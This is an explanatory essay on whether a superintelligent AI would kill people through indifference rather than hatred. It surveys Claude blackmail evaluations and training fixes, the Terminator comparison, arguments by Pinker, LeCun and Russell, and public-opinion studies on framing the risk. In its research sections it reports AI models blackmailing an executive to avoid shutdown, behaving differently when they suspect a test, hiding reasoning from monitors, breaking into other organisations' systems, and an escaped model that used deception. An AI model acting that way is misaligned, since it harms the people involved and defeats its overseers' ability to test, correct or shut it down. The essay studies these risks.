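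AI might also fail as a "hot mess", taking actions that further no consistent goal, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. The argument that indifference is sufficient for extinction would not cover such a system, because that argument assumes an agent that steadily pursues a goal. An incoherent AI with enough power might still kill people, but the deaths would be more like those from an industrial accident.

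### Whether training can instil concern

Anthropic later set out to eliminate the blackmail seen in these tests, which offers a way to study whether companies can train an AI to care about people. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first looked for the cause. Safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of a model acting on its own. The researchers concluded that in the office scenarios the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story, and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

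They then compared several kinds of training by the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with better ethical reasoning | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

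The second row is surprising because thousands of examples of the right behaviour in nearly the same situation had so little effect. Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked much better. The advice in the last row worked best and took far less data, even though the user faced the dilemma in those examples and the AI only gave advice. The quality of the explanations was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude, the rate was 19 per cent.

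They also trained models on documents about those principles and stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent even though the documents were not about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were previously trained on different documents about how they are supposed to behave.

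Training can change how a model treats people in situations the training never covered. It is less clear whether this amounts to concern for them. In a sample of its reasoning after the ethical training, the model rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic principles and accepted shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. A model might reason like that because it gives weight to the executive's welfare, or because it has learned a strong rule against manipulation. Either would protect the executive, but they could lead to different behavior in a situation where no rule applied and people would die as a side effect of something permitted, like covering farmland with solar panels.

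It is also uncertain how long the effect lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that it survived reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. But they tested this only on tasks designed to make the model harmless, the kind of reinforcement most favorable to the effect. Greenblatt's critic had doubted that concern for people would survive training for success, and this experiment does little to address that doubt. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

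OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success from training a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model do worse on questions similar to them, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. OpenAI presents this as an early result for one model, and other versions of the method may work better.

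Anthropic's own researchers became more guarded during the year. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results from May, in which some of the methods that Kutasov and colleagues tried also generalised poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone and appeared as safe on that test as Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods. In unfamiliar situations, however, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often.

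In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged that most current language models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Evidence from training supports both parts of that view, because people can make current models behave considerably better but cannot yet predict which improvements will carry over to new situations.

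### Why present models are a poor guide to a superintelligence

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting in the blackmail scenario, whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was being evaluated. What a model writes about this may not match what drives its behaviour. A superintelligence would be much better at recognising tests, and one that placed no value on humans would have good reason to pass them.

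Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. His team is working on tools that examine a model's internal activity instead. If these tools work, researchers might one day learn a system's motives without having to catch it misbehaving.

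Developers can miss misbehaviour even when they have a complete record of it. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems belonging to other organisations. It announced three in July. In August it found a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed.

Another limitation of the blackmail tests is that a model that spared the executive stood to lose its entire goal, whereas Christiano's argument is about an AI that would have to give up perhaps a billionth of its resources to spare humanity. A model that blackmails someone to avoid total failure might still accept a tiny loss to avoid killing anyone, so even a blackmail rate of 96 per cent does not refute him. Jaipersaud and Creager come closer to this case, since their model was more likely to refuse when the goal was less important. But nobody has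 measured what a model does when a tiny sacrifice would save everyone, which is the case that matters most for a superintelligence.

The models also got their goals from a few lines of instructions, which a few different lines could replace. The claim about indifference concerns final goals that an AI would keep and that people with less power than the AI could not change. Current models might have no such goals, or might have some that the tests did not reveal.

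No test can reproduce the power that the claim assumes. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. Developers can safely observe a system only where it could not succeed, and then have to hope that it would behave the same way where it could. If a test of an assistant in an imaginary office goes wrong, they can run it again, but the first time an AI could overpower everyone, they would be relying on a prediction that nobody had been able to check.

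## The Terminator comparison in fiction and commentary

Writers and film-makers have imagined for decades how an AI would treat people once it could overpower them all. The most famous example is Skynet, the military computer network in *The Terminator* (1984), which starts a nuclear war to wipe out humanity. "Malicious" is a poor description of Skynet, though researchers who worry about AI often call it that when they tell the public that a real AI would merely be indifferent.

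### What the machines in the stories want

In the first film Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains that the war began after the military trusted a new defence network, Skynet, to run everything. Skynet came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided to exterminate them. In *Terminator 2* (1991) a reprogrammed android gives a slightly different account. Skynet learns very quickly, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fires missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Neither character mentions hatred. Skynet kills people because they might destroy it, much as Omohundro's chess robot would kill someone who kept trying to unplug it. Skynet talks as if it despised people only later in the series, when it complains in *Terminator Genisys* (2015) that mankind's talk of peace is a lie.

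In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills four of the five astronauts on its ship after two of them discuss disconnecting it. It tells the survivor that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. Critics disagree about whether HAL is protecting the mission or itself, but in either case it kills the astronauts to remove them as obstacles, not to make them suffer.

Some fictional machines do hate people. In *The Matrix* (1999), Agent Smith, a program that polices a simulated world, tells a prisoner that humans are a plague. The machines Smith serves are less emotional and keep people alive as a source of power. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a military computer called AM has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive only because it hates them and wants to go on torturing them. AM is like the strongly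 hostile agent in the welfare example, which spares people to make them miserable.

| Story | Why the machine harms people | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* | Skynet sees all people as a threat | Instrumental |
| *Terminator 2* | Operators try to switch Skynet off | Instrumental |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | Astronauts plan to disconnect HAL | Instrumental |
| *The Matrix* | Machines use people for power, and Agent Smith loathes them | Instrumental, with hostility |
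| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | AM hates humanity | Hostility |
| *Fantasia* | An enchanted broom will not stop fetching water | Side effect |

*Fantasia* (1940) is the only story here in which the harm is a side effect, and nobody dies in it. The best-known fictional case of a whole planet being destroyed as a side effect involves aliens rather than AI. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a construction fleet demolishes Earth to make room for a bypass, and Douglas Adams treats it as comedy. Such stories are probably rare because they are hard to dramatize. An audience can follow a war against a machine that wants people dead, but the hero has no enemy to fight if a machine starves everyone by covering farmland with solar panels.

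### Why researchers reject the comparison

The neuroscientist and podcast host Sam Harris raised the subject with Yudkowsky in a conversation that MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). Harris wanted to dismiss the "cartoon fear" that AIs will spontaneously become malicious and send armies of robots against us. Yudkowsky replied that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said nobody sensible thinks that computer chips will break the laws of physics and suddenly want to be nasty to humans.

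Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, made a similar argument in the 2021 Vox podcast episode *An A.I. wrote this title*. The host, Matthew Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the danger was real. Piper answered that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and that stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged serious work on the problem by making it sound ridiculous.

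The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, has also had this problem with press coverage. Its Futures director, Emilia Javorsky, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first every article about the institute's AI work "had a Terminator in it". Javorsky objects that actual AI systems are not malevolent. But the article describes the robot in the films as driven only by ruthless logic, which would also describe an indifferent AI fairly well.

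In an interview, Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"*, Soares prefers a comparison to the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" episode of *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the workshop because that is an excellent way to be sure the cauldron is full and stays full, not because it rebels or acquires a will of its own. Yudkowsky told Harris a similar story about an AI that has to put two identical strawberries on a plate and builds giant fortresses around them to make as certain as possible that they stay there.

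*Fantasia* gets the absence of malice right, but it has its own defects as an illustration. The broom has no idea that Mickey exists, so it can't plan around him as a superintelligence would. It also has exactly the goal Mickey gave it, whereas Soares says in the same interview that nobody knows how to give a highly capable system any particular goal, and that this is a more important problem than choosing the right one.

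Retelling distorted the paperclip story in much the same way. Yudkowsky told Harris that, as far as he knew, he had invented the example on a mailing list, though it might have been Bostrom. In his version, an AI accidentally ends up with a goal that is best satisfied by tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips. People retold it as a story about an AI that runs a paperclip factory and follows its orders too far. Yudkowsky dislikes the change because it requires someone stupid enough to tell a superintelligence to make paperclips, which he considers a Hollywood plot.

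### The case for saying yes

In March 2022 the pseudonymous blogger skluug, who disclaims any relevant expertise, attacked these denials. *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* argues that the film is frightening for the same two reasons as the real risk: people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Skynet shows no loathing in the first two films. It acts to preserve itself, as explained in the clip that Yglesias played to Piper.

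skluug suspects that the denials have little to do with the plot. People think *The Terminator* is silly, researchers don't want to look silly, and so they say that their concern is something else. The blogger calls this dishonest, though not deliberately so, and also short-sighted. Much of what sounds silly about the film is that an AI exterminates humanity, and researchers go on to say that an AI might exterminate humanity. Listeners who have just heard that it is nothing like *The Terminator* may then wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something.

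A *Vox* article by Dylan Matthews, which said an AI disaster would be creepier than the film, supports the charge of confusion. It described one of Christiano's scenarios, in which AI systems seek influence, as if they would mainly persuade people. Christiano replied that by influence he also meant things like control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". A commenter who appears to be Matthews admitted under skluug's essay to not having seen the film for a while.

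Skluug is right about the plot and Harris and Piper are wrong, though their denials may be accurate about what most listeners have in mind. Yglesias, who took up skluug's argument in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, concedes that people who saw the two films once, twenty years ago, remember Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights. A press photograph of a metal skull with red eyes suggests malice, whatever Reese says about Skynet's reasons. Anyone who uses the comparison therefore has to explain, as Yglesias recommends, that it concerns events that happen mostly off screen. He thinks this is worth the effort because far more people will watch an exciting film than read Bostrom.

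### Which criticisms of the film hold up

Nobody in this dispute defends the time travel. Several other complaints are about things that matter to the argument.

In the films, human fighters hold out against Skynet for three decades and eventually destroy its defences. The claim about indifference assumes an AI that nobody could resist, so criticism of the comparison on this point is sound. skluug accepts the criticism and remarks that there would be no film if people didn't stand a chance, but points out that this makes the real risk worse than the one in *The Terminator*, not different in kind.

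The objection about robot bodies is weaker. A BBC article that Yglesias criticises reassured readers that AI systems were a long way from controlling a body. He calls this a red herring, since Skynet does most of its killing with missiles, which a computer can launch. Bodies still matter, though he does not discuss this, because a real Skynet would need people to run its power stations until robots could. In the films, Skynet puts captured survivors to work.

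*Terminator 2*, which dates Skynet's awakening to the minute, misleadingly suggests that Skynet became dangerous by becoming conscious. A real system would not have to be conscious to be dangerous. Yudkowsky insists that the first general AI will come from a laboratory that set out to build one, just as the first aeroplane did not assemble itself in a junk heap, and Soares says that no self-driving car will suddenly "wake up". Skynet's origin does not conflict with either claim, because its makers set out to build a powerful system that learns.

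The nuclear war in *The Terminator* also makes the danger seem to depend on a single foolish decision. In *Will AI destroy humanity?*, written after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superhuman AI, the columnist Rich Lowry (2026) argues that an AI apocalypse is implausible partly because people have seen the film and are unlikely to give an AI custody of nuclear weapons. That would be a good answer to someone who feared Skynet in particular, but it doesn't address an AI that takes the farmland or overheats the planet, since neither requires anyone to give it nuclear weapons.

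A more serious mismatch, which gets less attention, is that *The Terminator* illustrates just one of the three routes to extinction, the removal of people who pose a threat. Skynet attacks because people threaten it, and in the second film only after they have tried to switch it off. The other two routes would kill people however peaceful they were, though a viewer could reasonably conclude from Skynet that an AI would leave people alone if they left it alone.

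### The argument that machines have no drives

Confusing hostility with indifference is most harmful in a popular argument that AI is safe. According to this argument, people fight for power because evolution gave them drives and emotions, while machines have neither and so would have no motive to turn on us.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, wrote in a well-known answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" by assuming that clever robots would want to depose their masters. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes his suggestion that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. Pinker sees intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goals themselves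 as "extraneous to the intelligence" (quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords*, 2016).

Pinker's argument is very close to the orthogonality thesis. He gives a good reason not to expect malice from intelligence alone, but by the same reasoning, intelligence alone would not make a machine care about people. Hostile behaviour can also come from training, as it did in models trained on insecure code. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would have no alpha-male psychology, but it could still use the world's electricity for its calculations.

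Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about this for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. That is a little unfair, because in 2015 he considered an AI so good at one of its goals, such as commandeering energy, that it overrode others, such as human safety. He answered that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions, and that progress was "hype-defyingly slow", which left plenty of time for corrections. This addresses the indifference claim by denying that an AI with such goals would ever get overwhelming power, but it depends on a forecast that now looks wrong. Yglesias was already citing rapid progress in 2022, and AI systems have improved enormously since.

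ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprints another answer from Pinker. He argues that a system that pursued paperclips while oblivious to every other goal, such as not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and put it in charge. Whether to call such a system stupid is a matter of definition. Yudkowsky told Harris that anyone may decide not to call it intelligent, but it will still be building Dyson spheres. He also asked Harris to imagine someone offering humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would become extremely good at making paperclips, and would remember to grow food and do research so that they could make more. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as competent. Pinker's claim that nobody would build such a system is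 a real argument, but it concerns how likely an indifferent AI is, not what one would do.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Yann LeCun, then an AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, September 2019) that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct and, in some species, linked intelligence to dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, they wrote, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Even among animals, LeCun and Zador say, the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy.

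*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the example Stuart Russell gave in reply when LeCun posted the article online. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference. Russell stressed that the robot has "no hatred, no desire for power" and no built-in survival instinct.

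The rest of the argument is easier to follow with a formula. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the chance that the human switches it off is p. Let w be the weight the robot places on the human, and r what it expects to lose through retaliation if it presses the button. It presses if

p > w + r

Russell's example sets both w and r to zero, so any positive p is enough. If p were one in a thousand, a weight of two thousandths would protect the human.

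LeCun's main reply was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of the robot's objective, and that they would add more when unforeseen problems appeared, as societies do with laws. Zador argued that the coffee robot would face strong resistance. People would retaliate or build protector robots unless it was omnipotent, in which case it could put a force field around its off switch. LeCun added that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, that a specialised machine would always defeat a general one with similar computing power, and that the robot would have no reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee.

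These are serious arguments, but each rests on rejecting one of the conditions that the indifference claim assumes. Safeguards in the objective mean the AI gives humans some weight. Retaliation and specialised defenders mean it lacks overwhelming power. A robot that is finished after one cup of coffee has no open-ended goal. The force field is the closest to an objection about what an indifferent and all-powerful AI would do, but it only removes the motive of self-defence. It would not stop such an AI from taking the farmland. Russell also remarked that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

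LeCun and Russell then disagreed about how reliably people write good objectives. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun could fairly say that the company noticed the mistake and fixed it, but it was able to do so because the software could not resist, whereas a superintelligence could. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher acting as moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, and that Russell was not.

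LeCun's later proposals fit badly with the 2019 article's reassurance that machines are safe because they lack drives. In 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun called for engineers to build in guardrails such as subservience to humans and empathy, along with simple rules like not running people over, and described these as the AI equivalent of animals' instincts and drives. If machines need the right drives to be safe, lacking drives does not make them safe. LeCun had said much the same about safeguards in his exchange with Russell, so he had mostly improved on the article's argument rather than changed his mind.

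### Two arguments from the autumn of 2026

In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, published by the Fair Observer in October, the sociologist Ellis Cashmore (2026) says, like Pinker and LeCun, that people imagine AI rising against humanity because they attribute to it emotions and drives that machines do not have. This counts only against a hostile AI. Cashmore then observes that in Darwin's theory a form of life can survive without any conscious desire to, and that an unfeeling AI that modified its own code to compete for resources could develop tendencies towards self-preservation. LeCun and Zador had relied on the fact that AI systems never went through natural selection, but Cashmore's example suggests that these systems could still undergo something similar, and that a machine without feelings might then compete with people for the things they need.

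A month earlier, in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* (2026), the writer Oliver Kornetzke had offered a reassurance that does not depend on drives. Kornetzke grants that a superintelligence might have goals incompatible with ours and see us as a threat, but asks why it would choose extermination when it could negotiate, deter people, make itself indispensable or leave for the asteroids. Plants and fungi have traded nutrients for hundreds of millions of years without caring about each other.

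Kornetzke's argument addresses the right question, because it concerns what an AI would do if it felt nothing for people. But listing many alternatives to killing people does not show that any of them would suit the AI better, and an AI that gives humans no weight has no other reason to prefer them. Cooperation between plants and fungi lasts because each still needs something from the other. Kornetzke also suggests that an AI obsessed with knowledge would no more destroy the biosphere than burn the only copy of a library that took four billion years to write. But an AI that wanted only the information could copy it before destroying the biosphere.

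## What studies of the public show about the framing

The dispute over the Terminator comparison is partly about how audiences react, which researchers can measure. Pollsters have asked tens of thousands of people whether AI might end humanity, and several teams have tested which arguments change people's minds. Almost none of this work tests the effect of describing AI as indifferent rather than hostile.

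### What people expect

In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned has risen from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

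Polls in September 2026 produced higher figures. One is in the title of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But far fewer people expect extinction. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that spring, in which 27 per cent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

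Much of the gap between 27 and 73 per cent probably comes from differences in the questions, since people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. The way people enter an answer also matters. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a survey that asked Americans for the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. The average answer was 24 per cent and the median was 11. People gave much lower answers when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider. One of the buttons was labelled "<1%", which may have made a low answer seem more acceptable.

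None of these pollsters asked how AI would kill everyone, or whether it would mean to. Quinnipiac University came closest by also asking about people who use AI to harm others. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist there, says Americans are much more worried about this misuse than about future AI threatening humans.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 risks. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely than most others but more damaging. Compared with the experts, the voters were especially worried about misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, so the malice that worries the public most seems to be that of people using AI.

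There is only indirect evidence about what people imagine when they think of a dangerous AI. In a 2019 British survey known as "Scary Robots", 25 per cent of people thought AI meant robots. In a 2023 American survey, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), people were more concerned about sentient AI than about AI in general. Some may believe that an AI needs feelings to be dangerous, which contradicts the claim about indifference. Others may have assumed that a sentient AI would be more advanced.

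### The stories that podcast guests tell

More is known about people who discuss AI in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between 2018 and 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic ones, and grouped the arguments on each side by the causal story they relied on. Four of these stories concern the AI's motives.

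| Causal story | Guests conclude that people are | Arguments | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursues goals that have no place for humans | In danger | 14 | 12 |
| AI or robots turn hostile, as in *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein* | In danger | 4 | 4 |
| AI did not evolve, so it lacks the drives that would make it a threat | Safe | 6 | 5 |
| AI loses interest in humans, or is curious about them | Safe | 3 | 3 |

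Indifference was already these guests' usual explanation of how AI would kill people, more than three times as common as hostility. This is weak evidence about the public, since many of the guests are scientists or run technology companies.

In the bottom two rows, people are reassured by the absence of malice. Some guests expected an advanced AI to be fascinated by life at first and then turn its attention to other AIs, leaving humans unharmed. Such an AI would be indifferent in the sense used here. Another guest argued that a superintelligence would differ so much from people in ability that the two would have no reason to fight. People can make this mistake without hearing the indifference framing, but the framing would encourage it if listeners heard only that AI would not hate them.

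Koçak and colleagues also compared the optimists' reasoning with the pessimists'. About 40 per cent of the basic disagreements about existential risk concerned what causes what, 26 per cent concerned forecasts, and 11 per cent concerned values. Whether an AI that ignores people would kill them is a question about causes, so a better explanation of how that could happen might change some minds.

These counts depend on how language models grouped the arguments, which the two human reviewers did not assess. They checked whether the models had extracted 200 of the arguments correctly and had no reservations about 196 of them.

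### Whether human-like language changes minds

People who object to the Terminator comparison often object more generally to describing AI as if it were a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language affects readers. They wrote two versions of excerpts from published articles about language models and recommendation systems. For instance, they wrote that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version, and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other.

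Hou and colleagues gave these texts to 718 Americans, who answered questions before and after reading about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The statistical method they used can provide evidence for or against an effect. On 12 of the 13 measures, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions, and on the other it was inconclusive.

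Another 97 people read unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell sharply, and they became less confident in safety testing. But the evidence was too weak to show whether the excerpts changed their views about losing control of AI, the measure closest to the claim about indifference.

After reading about the dangers of AI, people also described a chatbot in more human terms in a short writing exercise. Warnings about AI may therefore encourage people to describe it in human terms, a habit many of those who issue them would like to discourage.

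The experiment suggests that a text's content matters more than its vocabulary, at least after one reading. It did not test whether motives make a difference, because the human-like versions described AI systems as thinking and deciding, not as hating anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, suggests that human-like framing may make speculative AI minds easier to picture, but says its causal role needs further study.

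Films might affect people more than a few changed phrases do, because people see them over many years. In a 2018 study, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have caused some of this opposition, or people who already distrusted armed machines may have chosen to watch such films.

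### Which arguments persuade

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an older experiment in which the blogger Scott Alexander asked about three thousand of his readers to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth was an unrelated essay about whether we live in a simulation. On average, concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two thirds of the increase remained a month later. The effects of the four AI risk essays did not differ significantly.

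Alexander also asked how likely a superintelligent AI was to "turn hostile to humanity". The average answer rose from 6.4 to 6.8. At least one of the essays used the paperclip example, in which the AI is not hostile to anyone. A reader convinced by that example could have answered that hostility was unlikely and still expected to die, or could have taken "hostile" loosely to mean dangerous. The answers do not show how each reader interpreted the word.

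Lyle Cantor, who wrote the paperclip essay, said in the discussion that the orthogonality thesis seemed to be the main obstacle to persuading people. He had assumed that most readers would expect a clever AI to see that paperclips were a stupid goal, so he raised that objection and answered it. One reader, who had never thought that an AI would reason like a human, found this patronising and stopped reading there.

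AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey that comes closest to comparing accounts of the danger. In the main round, 500 people each estimated the probability of doom before and after reading one of eleven arguments. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised the estimates most. In these, people's own goals go wrong, their tools become catastrophic, or events move too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next. One compares AI to a second species. Another, which is close to the claim about indifference, concerns competent agents whose goals conflict with ours. The argument that experts are worried did worst.

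The arguments had small effects, raising the average estimate by only about 1.3 percentage points. Twenty per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and the rest did not change theirs. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy about how AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the three least effective at raising estimates. Only about 45 people read each argument, so much of the ranking could be due to chance, and AI Impacts calls its own poll "small and scrappy".

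In an earlier round with fewer people, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In later rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. If the comparison is valid, how well an argument withstands a rebuttal may matter more than how alarming it sounds on its own.

In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put common objections to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine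 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the study had no comparison group. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also helped write the study. The book's argument does not depend on malice, so the result at least suggests that newcomers can find such an argument persuasive. However, nobody in the audience heard a version with a hostile AI.

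### Which messages make people want to act

Jain's poll shows that people can believe AI is dangerous without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans was shown four randomly chosen messages fifteen times and picked the most and least compelling each time. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last overall.

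Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers they have never experienced. Films help people imagine an AI takeover, but may also leave the impression that it belongs with "superhero villains". The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from work on other subjects and did not test them for AI. Their method also measures only relative appeal, so a message that ranked last of six could still make some people act.

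Campaigners who want to talk about extinction also worry that this might distract people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the two experiments where people rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe on a five-point scale, the items about catastrophe raised the ratings by about a quarter of a point.

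Reading about AI catastrophe did not consistently reduce people's concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but this effect did not recur in the larger third experiment. Throughout, people considered present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses more likely than extinction. Explaining the claim about indifference therefore probably won't distract people from present harms such as misinformation.

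Real events may do more than films or arguments to make an AI catastrophe seem plausible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people reacted to scripts about AI. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with a story about an OpenAI model that had escaped from its restricted test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified and no longer saw talk of catastrophic risks as scaremongering.

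The August groups also began to mention *The Terminator*, *2001* and other films, perhaps because Engagious had acknowledged in the new script that the risk sounded like Hollywood. Thinking of killer robots did not stop the participants from taking the risk seriously. Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so this is weak evidence against the idea that any association with *The Terminator* makes serious discussion impossible.

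A story about a particular person can also help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which the most compelling of several stories had an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, although it was the only one set in a hypothetical future. The researchers contrast this story with an example much like Yudkowsky's, in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell. They think most readers would struggle to see why that request was dangerous.

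### Likely benefits and costs of the framing

The main argument for telling people that AI could cause extinction through indifference rather than hatred is that this is more accurate. Whether it is more accurate depends on evidence about AI, not on surveys. But a more accurate statement does not always give listeners more accurate beliefs, and nobody has measured whether this one does.

The framing may also protect the subject from ridicule, as Piper and Harris hoped, though this too is a guess. The reactions Engagious saw suggest that ridicule may be less of a problem than it was, at least once people have heard about a real incident. The framing is probably more useful for answering the argument, made by several of Fridman's guests, that machines are harmless because they have no drives.

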